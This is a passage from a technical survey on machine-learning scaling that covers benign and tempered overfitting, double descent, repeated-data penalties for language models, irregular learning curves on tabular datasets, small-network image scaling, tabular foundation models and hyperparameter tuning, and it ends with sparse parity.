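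Two groups proved in 2023 that simple networks with a single input, x, do not overfit benignly. Both studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose output is a series of connected straight segments, and assumed that x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) study classification where the true label is always the same and each training label is flipped with probability p. If training settles on weights that are, at least locally, the smallest that fit every training label, flipped or not, with a fixed margin, then the error measured against the correct labels is proportional to p, whatever the number of units. Standard theory guarantees only that training in very small steps leads to weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for such a minimum. For these weights, the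 proved range of the error is much wider, from a multiple of p⁵ to a multiple of √p, but the overfitting is still tempered.

The proof resembles the calculation for the nearest-neighbour rule. Suppose a flipped example lies between two correctly labelled ones. With the smallest weights that fit all three, the network's output rises in a straight line from −1 at the flipped example to +1 at the next one. It crosses zero halfway, where the nearest-neighbour rule also changes its answer. About pn isolated examples like this each cause wrong answers over a width of about 1/n, so together they affect a share of the interval proportional to p.

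The theorem does not strictly cover the one-feature problem, because the more likely class changes at 0.5 and the noise varies with x. But the argument about isolated labels is local, so I expect a similar network that fits every label in that problem to have an error near 33%.

*Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studied regression using networks with the smallest weights that fit the data. Overfitting was tempered when measured by average absolute error and catastrophic when measured by average squared error. When two training examples lie very close together but have different labels, the network's output has to change steeply between them and can overshoot into a tall spike. The spikes are narrow, but squaring the error magnifies their height so much that the average diverges. With evenly spaced inputs, no two examples were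 very close together, and overfitting was tempered under both measures.

The height of a spike affects log loss but not classification accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the output. If an interpolating network misclassifies a third of new inputs and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.999, its log loss is about 2.3 nats, compared with 0.693 for a model that always outputs 50%.

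### Why more input dimensions help

A network can more easily confine a noisy label to a small region when the data has many input dimensions. Kornowski and colleagues also proved that, for random inputs on a sphere, overfitting is benign if the noise is below a certain level, the number of dimensions is at least on the order of the square of the number of examples, and the network's weights are close to the smallest that fit the data.

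Two random directions in a space with very many dimensions are almost at right angles, so a unit that responds to one mislabelled training example hardly responds to a new input. The network's output for the new input comes from its *bias terms*, constants that the units add regardless of the input. In this set-up, the bias terms push the output toward the majority label. Without them, a two-unit network that fits even one minority label is wrong on at least half of new inputs.

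The theorem requires about a million dimensions for 1,000 examples. In experiments with 500 and 2,000 examples, the change from tempered to benign was gradual and began at far fewer dimensions. Changing the number of units from 50 to 3,000 made almost no difference.

If the ratio of dimensions to examples matters, adding data without adding dimensions can make an interpolating network worse. Nikolaou observed this on the task with 16 irrelevant features. The excess error of a network with 512 hidden units, trained to fit every label, rose from 5.1 points with 256 examples to 7.5 points with 4,096. The same mechanism is unlikely to explain the decline that Franco and colleagues report, because with one input the ratio is tiny for any training set.

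### Is tempered overfitting inevitable in low dimensions?

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extends the negative results from particular networks to smooth functions in general. Under its conditions on the data and the measure of smoothness, any function that fits noisy data exactly, and is nearly as smooth as such a function can be, has an excess error that stays above a positive constant however large the sample. A smooth function can't return abruptly from a noisy label to the correct value, so each noisy label causes errors across a region of volume about 1/n, where n is the sample size.

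Allowing very narrow spikes avoids this problem. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, prove that a network can learn such spikes by ordinary gradient training if it starts from suitable weights. A small fraction of the units start with ordinary random weights and learn the overall pattern. Each of the others responds at first only to a tiny patch of the input space. With n training examples on a circle, each patch has a width of order 1/n², so n patches cover only about 1/n of the circle. The excess squared error then goes to zero as n grows, even though the network fits every label. But the initial weights have to be chosen based on the sample size, and the training time grows roughly as n³.

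A third approach, in Madhow and Wang's *Deep lifts* (2026), ignores the training method and considers a network drawn at random from all those of a given size that fit the training data. If a much smaller network could also explain the data and the labels have no noise, the random network's error falls quickly, as 1/n apart from logarithmic factors, even though the network is large and fits every label.

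When a fixed share of the labels is corrupted, Madhow and Wang can prove only an upper limit on the error. This limit is proportional to the share of corrupted labels times the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide, it is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is corrupted.

### Double descent

In all the cases so far, the learner had more than enough capacity to fit the training labels. The worst results often come from a model that can only just fit them. As a model grows, its test error may fall, rise to a peak near that size, and then fall again. Belkin and colleagues named this curve *double descent* in 2019, and Nakkiran and colleagues soon reported it in deep networks.

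Nikolaou measured the curve by fitting a linear combination of random ReLU features to 512 training examples with noisy labels, varying the number of features.

| Features | Excess error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3.4 |
| 528 | 33 |
| 4,096 | 9.9 |

At the peak, retraining the model on a fresh sample changed its predictions almost at random. The model did much better with 4,096 features than at the peak, but its excess error was still about three times as high as with 64 features. Comparing only two sizes could therefore lead a researcher to conclude either that larger models do better or that they do worse, depending on which sizes they picked.

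The peak also appears when the model stays the same and the dataset grows. Linear regression with 100 independent, normally distributed features allows an exact calculation. Assume that always predicting zero has an excess squared error of 1, that the label noise has a variance of 0.1, and that the model uses the smallest weights that fit the data when several choices fit equally well. With n training examples, the expected excess error is

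(1 − n/100) + 0.1·n/(99 − n) for n below 99, and 0.1·100/(n − 101) for n above 101.

| Training examples | Excess error without label noise | Added by label noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 68 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 110 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

From about 68 examples to about 100, more data makes the predictions worse. When there are nearly as many examples as features, few choices of weights fit the labels, and those few involve very large weights that amplify the noise. The model can fit fewer examples with small weights, while with many more it can no longer fit the noise and has to average over it. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) reports the same peak in error for the Fisher classifier, an early linear method, also highest when the number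 of examples equals the number of features.

Without label noise, the error in this example falls steadily. In other models a peak can appear even when the labels are exact, as it did for Maloney and colleagues, because anything the model cannot represent acts like noise. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case in a toy network that compressed 10,000 rarely active features into two numbers and then reconstructed them. The network memorized individual examples when it had little data and learned a few of the features when it had a lot, and its test loss rose in between.

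Two outside researchers reproduced this pattern. In one replication, the loss at the peak was thousands of times higher than in the original, and neither side could explain why. So even for a toy network, the height of the peak depends on details that may be missing from a published description.

### Early stopping, weight decay and averaging

These results describe what happens when nothing stops a model from fitting the noise. In practice several common techniques do.

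*Early stopping* ends training before the network has fitted the noise. Mallinar and colleagues trained a network to learn a constant from noisy measurements. Its test error quickly came close to the optimum, but began to rise once the training error dropped below the noise level, which requires fitting the noise. On a task with two kinds of digits from SVHN, where many training labels were flipped, networks stopped at the best moment approached zero error on correct labels as the data grew, while the same kind of network trained to fit every label did not.

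*Weight decay* penalizes large weights, so changing the network's output to fit an odd label lowers the total loss by less. In the kernel theory of Mallinar and colleagues, any fixed positive penalty of this kind makes the fit benign. In Nikolaou's experiment with random features, a small penalty removed the double-descent peak.

Averaging several models helps if their errors are independent. Suppose 25 nearest-neighbour classifiers, each trained on its own large sample from the one-feature problem, vote on the class of a new input. Their 25 labels are independent, so by the formula for k neighbours the error falls from 33.3% to 25.9%. If all 25 were trained on the same sample, they would return the same label and the vote would change nothing. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that most of the models share.

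### Training on the same text more than once

Most language models don't train long enough to fit every label, because they see most of their text only once or a few times. On the first pass, a network predicts each token before training on it, so the randomness in that token can't have influenced the prediction. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula assumes every training token is new, so it describes training in which fitted noise has almost no effect.

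That assumption is becoming less realistic, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to about four times works nearly as well as training on fresh text. In their formula, each further pass helps less, until it adds nothing, but it never does harm.

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and found that this formula predicts too low a loss after many passes. Their simplest correction adds a penalty to Hoffmann's formula,

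penalty = P·R·N/U,

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens and P a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the amount of unique data. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut the constant by about 70%, as one would expect if the penalty comes from memorization.

A larger model can still be the better choice if it makes fewer passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. They trained the model that each formula recommended, using a more detailed version of their own formula.

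| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Test loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that in models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a theoretical study of linear regression, reaches the conclusion in its title.

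The extra loss from repeating text instead of using fresh text was almost proportional to R·N/U, the same combination that Lovelace and colleagues use. According to the fitted formula, five passes add about 0.09 bits per byte of text to the loss if the model has one unique token per parameter, but only 0.004 if it has 20. So repetition raises the loss only slightly at the ratio of data to parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, but much more when a large model trains on a small dataset.

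Some of Chai and Xiong's models got worse with more training. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text, the final loss was higher with repetition. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of passes hardly changed.

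The order of the text also mattered. Repeating one portion several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the models trained on every token equally often.

The same problem occurs outside language. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) trained networks to predict the forces on atoms, using 100 passes over the data. The loss followed a power law in compute during the early passes, then departed from it as the networks overfitted. Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the examples, restored the power law with the same exponent as in single-pass training.

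## How often do more data or more parameters fail to help on small real datasets?

Most of the failures so far came from artificial data. To find out how common they are on real data, Yan and colleagues measured learning curves for 32 learning methods on 265 public classification datasets. These datasets are tables, in which each row is an example and each column a feature. About 15% of the curves were *ill-behaved*, meaning that at some point more data raised the error or broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns. (An earlier version of the study, with 28 methods, gave 14%.)

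### Telling a real rise in error from noise

The smallest training sets had 16 examples, and each size was about 9% larger than the one before. At every size, Yan and colleagues trained each method 25 times on different random splits of the data, with default settings, and averaged the error on held-out examples. This took 800,000 hours of processor time.

They looked for two kinds of violation. A curve is *non-monotone* if the error is higher at some size than at a smaller one. They measure the violation by the largest such rise,

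max [C(m) − C(n)] over all pairs of sizes with n < m,

where C(n) is the average error after n training examples. A curve is *non-convex* if the error at some size lies above the straight line that joins the errors at a smaller and a larger size.

Averages of 25 runs fluctuate, so almost every curve rises a little somewhere. Yan and colleagues therefore counted a rise between two training sizes only if it passed a significance test, and they made the test stricter in proportion to the number of pairs of sizes. A dataset with 10,000 rows leaves 8,100 for training, which allows 72 sizes and 2,556 pairs, so a rise counts only if chance would produce one that large less than once in about 50,000 tries. A slightly milder correction raises the share of ill-behaved curves to 19%. On the other hand, the 25 runs all reuse the same dataset, so they are less independent than the test assumes.

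On the 265 datasets, 9.6% of the curves were non-monotone and 12.3% were non-convex, with a large overlap. More data did harm only in the non-monotone cases. About 10% were flat, so more data made almost no difference.

The share of ill-behaved curves varies greatly between methods, which the averages don't show. The table gives this share with the raw features and after *standardisation*, which rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

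| Method | Raw features | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 1.5% | not tested |
| TabPFN v2 (a network pretrained on artificial tables) | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| RealMLP (a multilayer perceptron with carefully chosen defaults) | 5.3% | not tested |
| Multilayer perceptron | 27.9% | 16.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 37.7% |
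| Support vector machine with a sigmoid similarity function | 58.1% | 42.6% |
| TabNet (a deep network for tables) | 74.3% | not tested |

A *multilayer perceptron*, the plain kind of network that Franco and colleagues used, connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. More than a quarter of its curves were ill-behaved, compared with only about one in twenty for RealMLP, which is the same kind of network with better-prepared inputs and better settings. The comparison somewhat favors RealMLP and TabPFN, because their developers had used some of these datasets while designing them.

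### Peaks, sudden drops and dips

In *peaking*, the error rises and then falls again, as in double descent. Linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of the Fisher classifier, showed peaking on about a quarter of the datasets.

Many of the multilayer perceptron's peaks had a more trivial cause: the way the software splits the training data into small batches. Yan and colleagues noticed that these peaks occurred at the same training sizes on different datasets. The last batch contains whatever examples are left over. With batches of 200, for example, a training set of 401 examples leaves one for the last batch, and adjusting the whole network to fit it can spoil the training. On a more carefully curated subset of 72 datasets, standardisation removed all of these peaks and reduced the share of ill-behaved curves from 29% to 7%.

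A *phase transition* is a sudden improvement after a stretch of slow progress. It makes a curve non-convex, but more data still helps. Most of TabNet's violations were phase transitions. Yan and colleagues suspect that TabNet's default settings suit large datasets but not small ones, and it did perform well on the larger ones. Rescaling the features removed the multilayer perceptron's phase transitions.

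In *dipping*, the error rises as training examples are added and does not come back down. It affected 6.9% of all curves and 46% of those for the sigmoid support vector machine, a method for finding the widest gap between the classes. Some of these curves might have recovered if the datasets had been larger. Even tree ensembles, whose error usually falls steadily with more data, dipped badly on a dataset of endgames from the board game dou shou qi, and nobody has explained why.

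### Why some dips never recover

Loog and Duin described dipping in 2012. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, explain that it occurs only when the method cannot represent the true rule and minimises something other than the error the curve shows. Peaking requires neither condition.

For example, the *nearest-centroid* rule averages the training inputs of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closer average. Suppose half of all examples are As, all at x = 0. The other half are Bs, with nine tenths at x = 1 and one tenth at x = −19.

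With one training example from each class, the B is at 1 with probability 0.9. The rule then misclassifies only the Bs at −19, an error of 5%. With probability 0.1, the B is at −19, and the rule misclassifies all the Bs at 1, an error of 45%. The expected error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 45% = 9%.

With unlimited data, the average of the Bs settles at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−19) = −1. The Bs at 1 are now closer to the As' average of 0, so the rule misclassifies them and the error is 45%. More data cannot lower this error because it only makes the estimates of the two averages more precise, and those averages are the wrong basis for classification here. The small sample did better because it usually missed the outliers.

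A larger model fixes this kind of dipping. Viering and Loog point out that if a model can represent the true probabilities, minimising a suitable loss, such as log loss, also minimises the error rate. In the example, a network that can mark off a region on each side of the As would make no errors. This kind of dipping can't explain the decline that Franco and colleagues report on the one-feature problem, because their large network could represent the true probabilities very closely.

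### Fitting and comparing irregular curves

A power law with a constant can only fall, so it can't fit a curve with a peak or a dip. When Yan and colleagues fitted such a formula, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones.

In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, Ding (2026) had 127 graduate students fit power laws to six older methods on 18 datasets. R² was above 0.8 in 77.7% of cases, but that is easy to reach when each curve has only seven points and the formula has three adjustable constants. When several students worked on the same dataset and method, their exponents typically varied by about 14%, even though they used the same random seed and the same instructions, which left some choices open, such as how to fill in missing values.

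Learning curves can also cross, so the best method on a small training set may not be the best on a larger one. Yan and colleagues ran elimination contests among five methods whose curves often cross, dropping the weakest as the training set grew. When a contest started with 16 examples, the winner was neither of the two best methods about 80% of the time. Starting with 59 examples made the contests much more reliable.

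### Networks of 18 sizes on the same photographs

Yan and colleagues varied the amount of data but kept model size fixed, whereas Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) varied model size on a fixed dataset in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*. They trained 90 image networks on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The networks had 18 sizes, from 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters, with five random starts for each. Eight sizes used ScaleCNN, a plain convolutional network, and ten used MobileNetV2, a design that saves computation on small devices. Within each design, only the width varied.

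| Design | Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleCNN | 22,000 | 41.71% | 1.3 |
| ScaleCNN | 307,000 | 66.49% | 7.3 |
| ScaleCNN | 1.2 million | 71.81% | 11.0 |
| ScaleCNN | 4.7 million | 75.32% | 8.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 214,000 | 51.91% | 1.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.4 million | 67.00% | 5.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 million | 70.01% | 5.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.8 million | 70.15% | 7.2 |

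Larger networks did better at every step in this table. A power law fitted to the error rate has an exponent of 0.156 for ScaleCNN and 0.106 for MobileNetV2. At those rates, halving the error would take 85 times as many parameters for ScaleCNN and about 690 times as many for MobileNetV2.

But progress slowed as the networks grew. Between neighbouring sizes, ScaleCNN's exponent fell from 0.23 for the smallest networks to about 0.10 for the largest. MobileNetV2's fell to 0.006 between 9.0 and 19.8 million parameters, where accuracy rose by 0.14 points, less than the variation between random starts.

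ScaleCNN's exponent may have fallen only because Alnemari and colleagues left a constant error term out of their formula. With a constant error of about 20% added, the exponent becomes 0.40 and the formula matches all eight measured accuracies to within half a percentage point.

Alnemari and colleagues note that their exponents are 1.4 to 2 times as large as the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models. This comparison means little, as they partly acknowledge, because Kaplan's exponent describes log loss and theirs describe the error rate, which depends only on the class the network picks. The only log loss they report, on the training images, fell with exponents of 0.84 and 0.30. These are several times the exponents for test error, though part of the difference comes from overfitting.

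### What the plateau shows

MobileNetV2's plateau at 30% error is not the Bayes error. ScaleCNN reached 24.7% on the same images with a quarter of the parameters.

The plateau doesn't show that MobileNetV2 has reached the limit of what it can learn either, because the dataset never grew. Larger networks need more data to avoid overfitting, but the largest network here was 900 times the size of the smallest and had no extra data. It had 396 parameters for every training image. The largest ScaleCNN networks already fitted their training images almost perfectly, with an average log loss of 0.028 nats, so an even larger one could learn little more from them. Training the same networks on more images would test whether the design is at its limit. Nobody knows whether ScaleCNN would level off too, because its largest version had only 4.7 million parameters.

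### Do small and large networks make different mistakes?

Alnemari and colleagues also compared which images the networks got wrong. The smallest and largest ScaleCNNs both misclassified 35% of the test images that at least one of them got wrong. For two copies of the smallest network with different random starts, the figure was 70%. They conclude that shrinking a network changes which inputs it gets wrong as well as how many.

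The error counts support a weaker conclusion, that the low overlap mostly reflects errors the large network corrected and that chance could explain the rest. The smallest network misclassified about 5,830 of the 10,000 test images and the largest about 2,470. With an overlap of 35%, they must have shared about 2,150 errors, so the large network got only about 320 images wrong that the small one got right. Two copies of the small network differ more, with each getting about 1,000 images wrong that the other gets right.

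The differences between classes are more convincing. Average accuracy on the five hardest classes rose from 10% in the smallest ScaleCNN to 53% in the largest, while on the five easiest it rose only from 78% to 94%. The hardest classes were mostly lookalikes, such as boys and girls or maples and oaks. The smallest network had therefore learned almost nothing about some classes, even though its average accuracy was 42%. Alnemari and colleagues warn that small networks may neglect rare but important cases in the same way. They can't test this with CIFAR-100, because every class has the same number of images.

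Calibration got worse as the networks grew, at least at first. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within 15 groups of predictions, sorted by confidence. The ScaleCNN with 1.2 million parameters was right 72% of the time but had an average confidence of 83%.

The smallest network's calibration error of 1.3 points means that its probabilities were about right in most groups. Alnemari and colleagues suspect that the error is low only because the network's average confidence and average accuracy happen to match, at about 42%. That seems wrong, because the error is calculated from the gap within each group, so matching overall averages can't make it low by themselves. The network's confidence also varied, averaging 57% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong.

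### Do larger networks help on tables?

Tables are hard for neural networks because their columns mix different kinds of information, such as ages, postcodes and yes-or-no answers, often with gaps. Gradient-boosted decision trees were the usual choice for years. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *OmniTabBench* that some studies found boosted trees better than neural networks and others found the opposite, some using only 5 or 11 datasets. Their own comparison covers 3,030 datasets, and no method won overall when all were run at their default settings.

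Comparing networks with trees doesn't show whether large networks beat small ones. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, studied network size directly. They trained 95,700 multilayer perceptrons with roughly 10,000 to 10 million parameters on eight large tables, using between 10,000 and about 10 million training rows.

When the test rows came from the same period as the training rows, larger networks did better on almost every table, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. When the test rows came from a later period, as they usually do in practice, more data still helped, but about 100,000 parameters were enough on most of the tables. (One of the eight tables contains search results, and there the test rows came from different searches instead of a later period.)

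More data could also make predictions worse. Rubachev and colleagues sometimes chose each network's settings by its performance on rows from the training period. On several tables, more training data then improved predictions for that period but worsened them for the later one. This resembles dipping, because the network minimises its error on one distribution and is tested on another. Scaling laws assume that the distribution stays the same, so they don't cover this case.

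These tables were not simple problems. With a constant subtracted, the exponents for data ranged from 0.34 for financial markets to almost zero for delivery times. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), which uses insurance tables with up to about 4 million rows, reports that larger networks could do better even on small fractions of the data if their design suited the task.

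### Moving the scale to pretraining

On small tables, the strongest results since 2025 have come from networks that do not train on the table. TabPFN, made by Prior Labs, is the best-known example. It takes the labelled rows and a new row as input and outputs a probability for each class, without changing its parameters.

The network learns to do this in advance from artificial tables. For each table, a program randomly generates a process that produces features and labels, samples rows from it and hides some of the labels. The network is trained to predict the hidden labels. With log loss as the training objective, the best possible prediction is an average of the true probabilities over all the artificial problems that could have produced the visible rows, weighted by how likely each problem is given those rows. Given a few hundred rows from the one-feature problem, the network should therefore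 output something close to x, provided similar problems are common among its artificial tables.

The scale of this pretraining doesn't depend on the size of the user's table. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the first TabPFN was trained on millions of artificial datasets, and Google's TabFM on hundreds of millions. Noisy labels in a small table can't distort the network's parameters, because they are already fixed.

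Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that pretrained networks now top boosted trees and lead TabArena, a standard benchmark of 51 tables. Prior Labs is evaluating its own product, but others have found similar results with an earlier version. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

The networks have also grown, though not steadily. The first TabPFN had 26 million parameters, the second had 7 million for classification, TabPFN-3 had 53 million and TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million. The artificial tables and the design changed along with the size, so comparing these releases doesn't show how much the extra parameters contributed. On some tables the size hardly matters. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports nearly identical scores on eight health datasets when TabPFN-3 ran at half its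 depth.

Prior Labs found that carefully tuned multilayer perceptrons still did best, ahead of pretrained networks, on large tables and on tables where the test rows came from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital. Rubachev and colleagues widened the gap between the training and test periods on three tables. TabPFN-3.5's predictions eventually got worse as they gave it more rows from the training period, even when the input also included rows from closer to the test period.

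Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, measured scaling laws for pretraining with more than 6,000 training runs of a simplified TabPFN. Performance on both artificial and real tables followed a power law in compute plus a constant. The best allocation of compute put more into parameters for artificial test tables and more into pretraining data for real ones. The artificial tables also needed more rows and columns as compute increased, because neither a narrow nor a wide fixed range of sizes did best at every budget.

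Hog and colleagues also found that a scaling law can fit closely and still overestimate performance. If researchers pick the best network at each compute budget by its scores on a few real tables, some of the chosen networks will have scored well by luck. A law fitted to those scores predicts better performance than the networks achieve on a new table. This bias shrank to the level of the fitting error with 8 tables for log loss, and with 20 for a measure of how well the network ranks examples.

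## When does the fault lie in training rather than in scale?

Poor training can look like a failure of scaling. In Yan and colleagues' study, for example, multilayer perceptrons with better inputs and settings had far fewer ill-behaved learning curves.

A network gets close to the underlying distribution only if some setting of its parameters comes close, the training examples contain enough information to identify such a setting, and the training procedure reaches it. The procedure is nearly always a form of *gradient descent*. The *gradient* measures how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and each training step uses it to move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps are not guaranteed to reach the best setting.

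The training loss helps to tell the three apart. A large network can represent everything that a smaller one can, so its lowest possible training loss is never higher. If it ends up with a higher training loss anyway, the fault lies in training. For a large network and a large sample from the one-feature problem, the known limit of 0.5 nats makes the diagnosis easier still:

| Training loss (nats) | Loss on new examples (nats) | Likely explanation |
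|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | nothing is left to learn |
| 0.56 | 0.56 | training stopped too early or got stuck |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | training failed and the network outputs 50% everywhere |
| 0.10 | well above 0.50 | the network fitted the noise |

### What the data allow and what Adam finds

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) calculates the limit set by the data and compares it with the result of ordinary training. The data come from a "teacher" network with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units of decreasing importance, with noise added to its outputs. Averaging over all possible teachers, each weighted by its probability given the data, gives the lowest expected error any method can reach from those examples. Unlike the Bayes error, this limit falls as the number of examples grows.

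With few examples, only the teacher's most important units are identifiable. As the number of examples n increases, more units become identifiable one after another, each abruptly. In one setting, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the number of identifiable units and halves the lowest possible error. Once all 100 units are identifiable, this error falls faster, in proportion to 1/n.

Nguyen and Barbier then trained "student" networks with Adam. Students with about as many units as the data could identify came close to the calculated limit and followed the same power laws. Wider students did worse, because Adam used the extra units to fit noise. The width was not harmful in itself, since the ideal calculation averages over networks with all 100 units. Adam's way of setting the extra weights caused the loss. (The task was regression, and the formulas rest on approximations from statistical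 physics, though simulations agreed with them.)

### How many settings does a fair test need?

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate and the batch size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues measured how much this choice affects scaling laws. They trained language models with 4 to 268 million parameters, using 32 tokens of text per parameter. For each run they drew seven hyperparameters at random from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate. They fitted scaling laws to the best runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on larger models.

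The fit depended on the number of configurations tried at each size. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The middle columns below give the chance, calculated from these shares, that a search finds at least one such configuration.

| Configurations tried per size | Chance at 4 million parameters | Chance at 134 million | Scaling law |
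|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% | not visible |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% | too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | 99.5% | practically 100% | clearly visible, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | practically 100% | practically 100% | accurate |

An error of 0.1 bits per character in a model's loss is too large for fitting a precise scaling law. At about four characters per token, that is 0.28 nats per token. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the loss falls by only about 0.54 nats between 4 and 34 million parameters, so an error of that size in one model could hide about half of that drop.

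Other choices had less effect on whether a scaling law appeared. Different ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared prediction error on the largest model by 98%, but a rough law was visible without it.

According to Lourie and colleagues, large models are easier to tune because fewer settings effectively matter. The number that do, γ, falls toward one as models grow. The error remaining after M random configurations shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ), so cutting it tenfold takes about three times as many configurations if γ is 1 and 100 times as many if γ is 4.

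Small models can be tuned thoroughly because each training run takes little compute. When data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows as the square of model size, so a run with a billion parameters takes over 60,000 times as much compute as a run with 4 million.

Tuning can also determine which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that rescale their internal signals before each processing step with transformers that rescale them afterwards. Those that rescale afterwards were harder to tune at every size, and at 134 million parameters many of their runs still ended at a clearly worse loss. They also had higher losses in the range measured, but it remained unclear which design would be better at large scale, because the extrapolated result depended on whether the two fitted laws had to share the same irreducible loss.

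### What this means for reports of failed scaling

A study that tries one configuration for each network size may be measuring how well that configuration suits each size. The comparison of two networks on the one-feature problem may have this problem. A fair comparison requires searching configurations equally thoroughly for every size and reporting the training loss.

But poor tuning may not explain every result in which the larger network does worse. In these language models, it hurt the small ones most, which would exaggerate the benefit of scale rather than hide it. The larger models also trained on more text. When Lourie and colleagues increased only the number of parameters or only the amount of text, and kept the other small, tuning became only slightly easier. Many experiments on small tasks enlarge the network but not the dataset, so there is little reason to expect their large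 networks to be easy to tune.

These models also differed from small classifiers in that they predicted tokens from a huge vocabulary and had enough text to avoid repeating it, so they had little opportunity to memorise noise. Nobody has measured how the share of good configurations changes with network size on a simple two-class problem with a small, noisy dataset.

On such a problem, a large search also inflates the best validation score. Suppose 256 configurations, each with a true accuracy of 75%, are compared on 1,000 validation examples. If their errors were independent, the best one would look almost 4 points better than it is. In practice their errors overlap, so the bias is smaller, but the final score still has to come from separate test data.

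### An early case of unused capacity

The suspicion that training wastes the capacity of large networks is older than scaling laws. Dauphin and Bengio (2013), in *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 to 15,000 units on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They measured training error, which overfitting cannot raise.

Larger networks had lower training error, but the benefit of each added unit fell about tenfold between 1,000 and 2,000 units. Dauphin and Bengio compared this benefit with that of a crude alternative, using each new unit to recognise a single misclassified photograph, which would remove at least one error per unit. Beyond 5,000 units, each unit added to the trained networks removed less than one error on average, so training left much of the added capacity unused.

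Dauphin and Bengio blamed gradient descent itself. But they tried only two learning rates and stopped after 300 passes through the data. By the standards of the 2026 study, that search was far too small to rule out bad settings as the cause.

### Sparse parity: easy to represent and hard to find

Some problems remain hard for gradient descent even with good settings. The best-studied example is *sparse parity*. Each input is a string of n random bits, and the label indicates whether k particular bits contain an odd number of ones. The learner does not know which k bits matter. The labels have no noise, so the Bayes error is zero.

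A tiny network can represent the rule. Suppose three bits matter, and let s be the number of ones among them. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Three such units can compute

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2),

which is 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, exactly the parity. The weights on all the other bits are zero. With 50 input bits, this network has fewer than 160 parameters.

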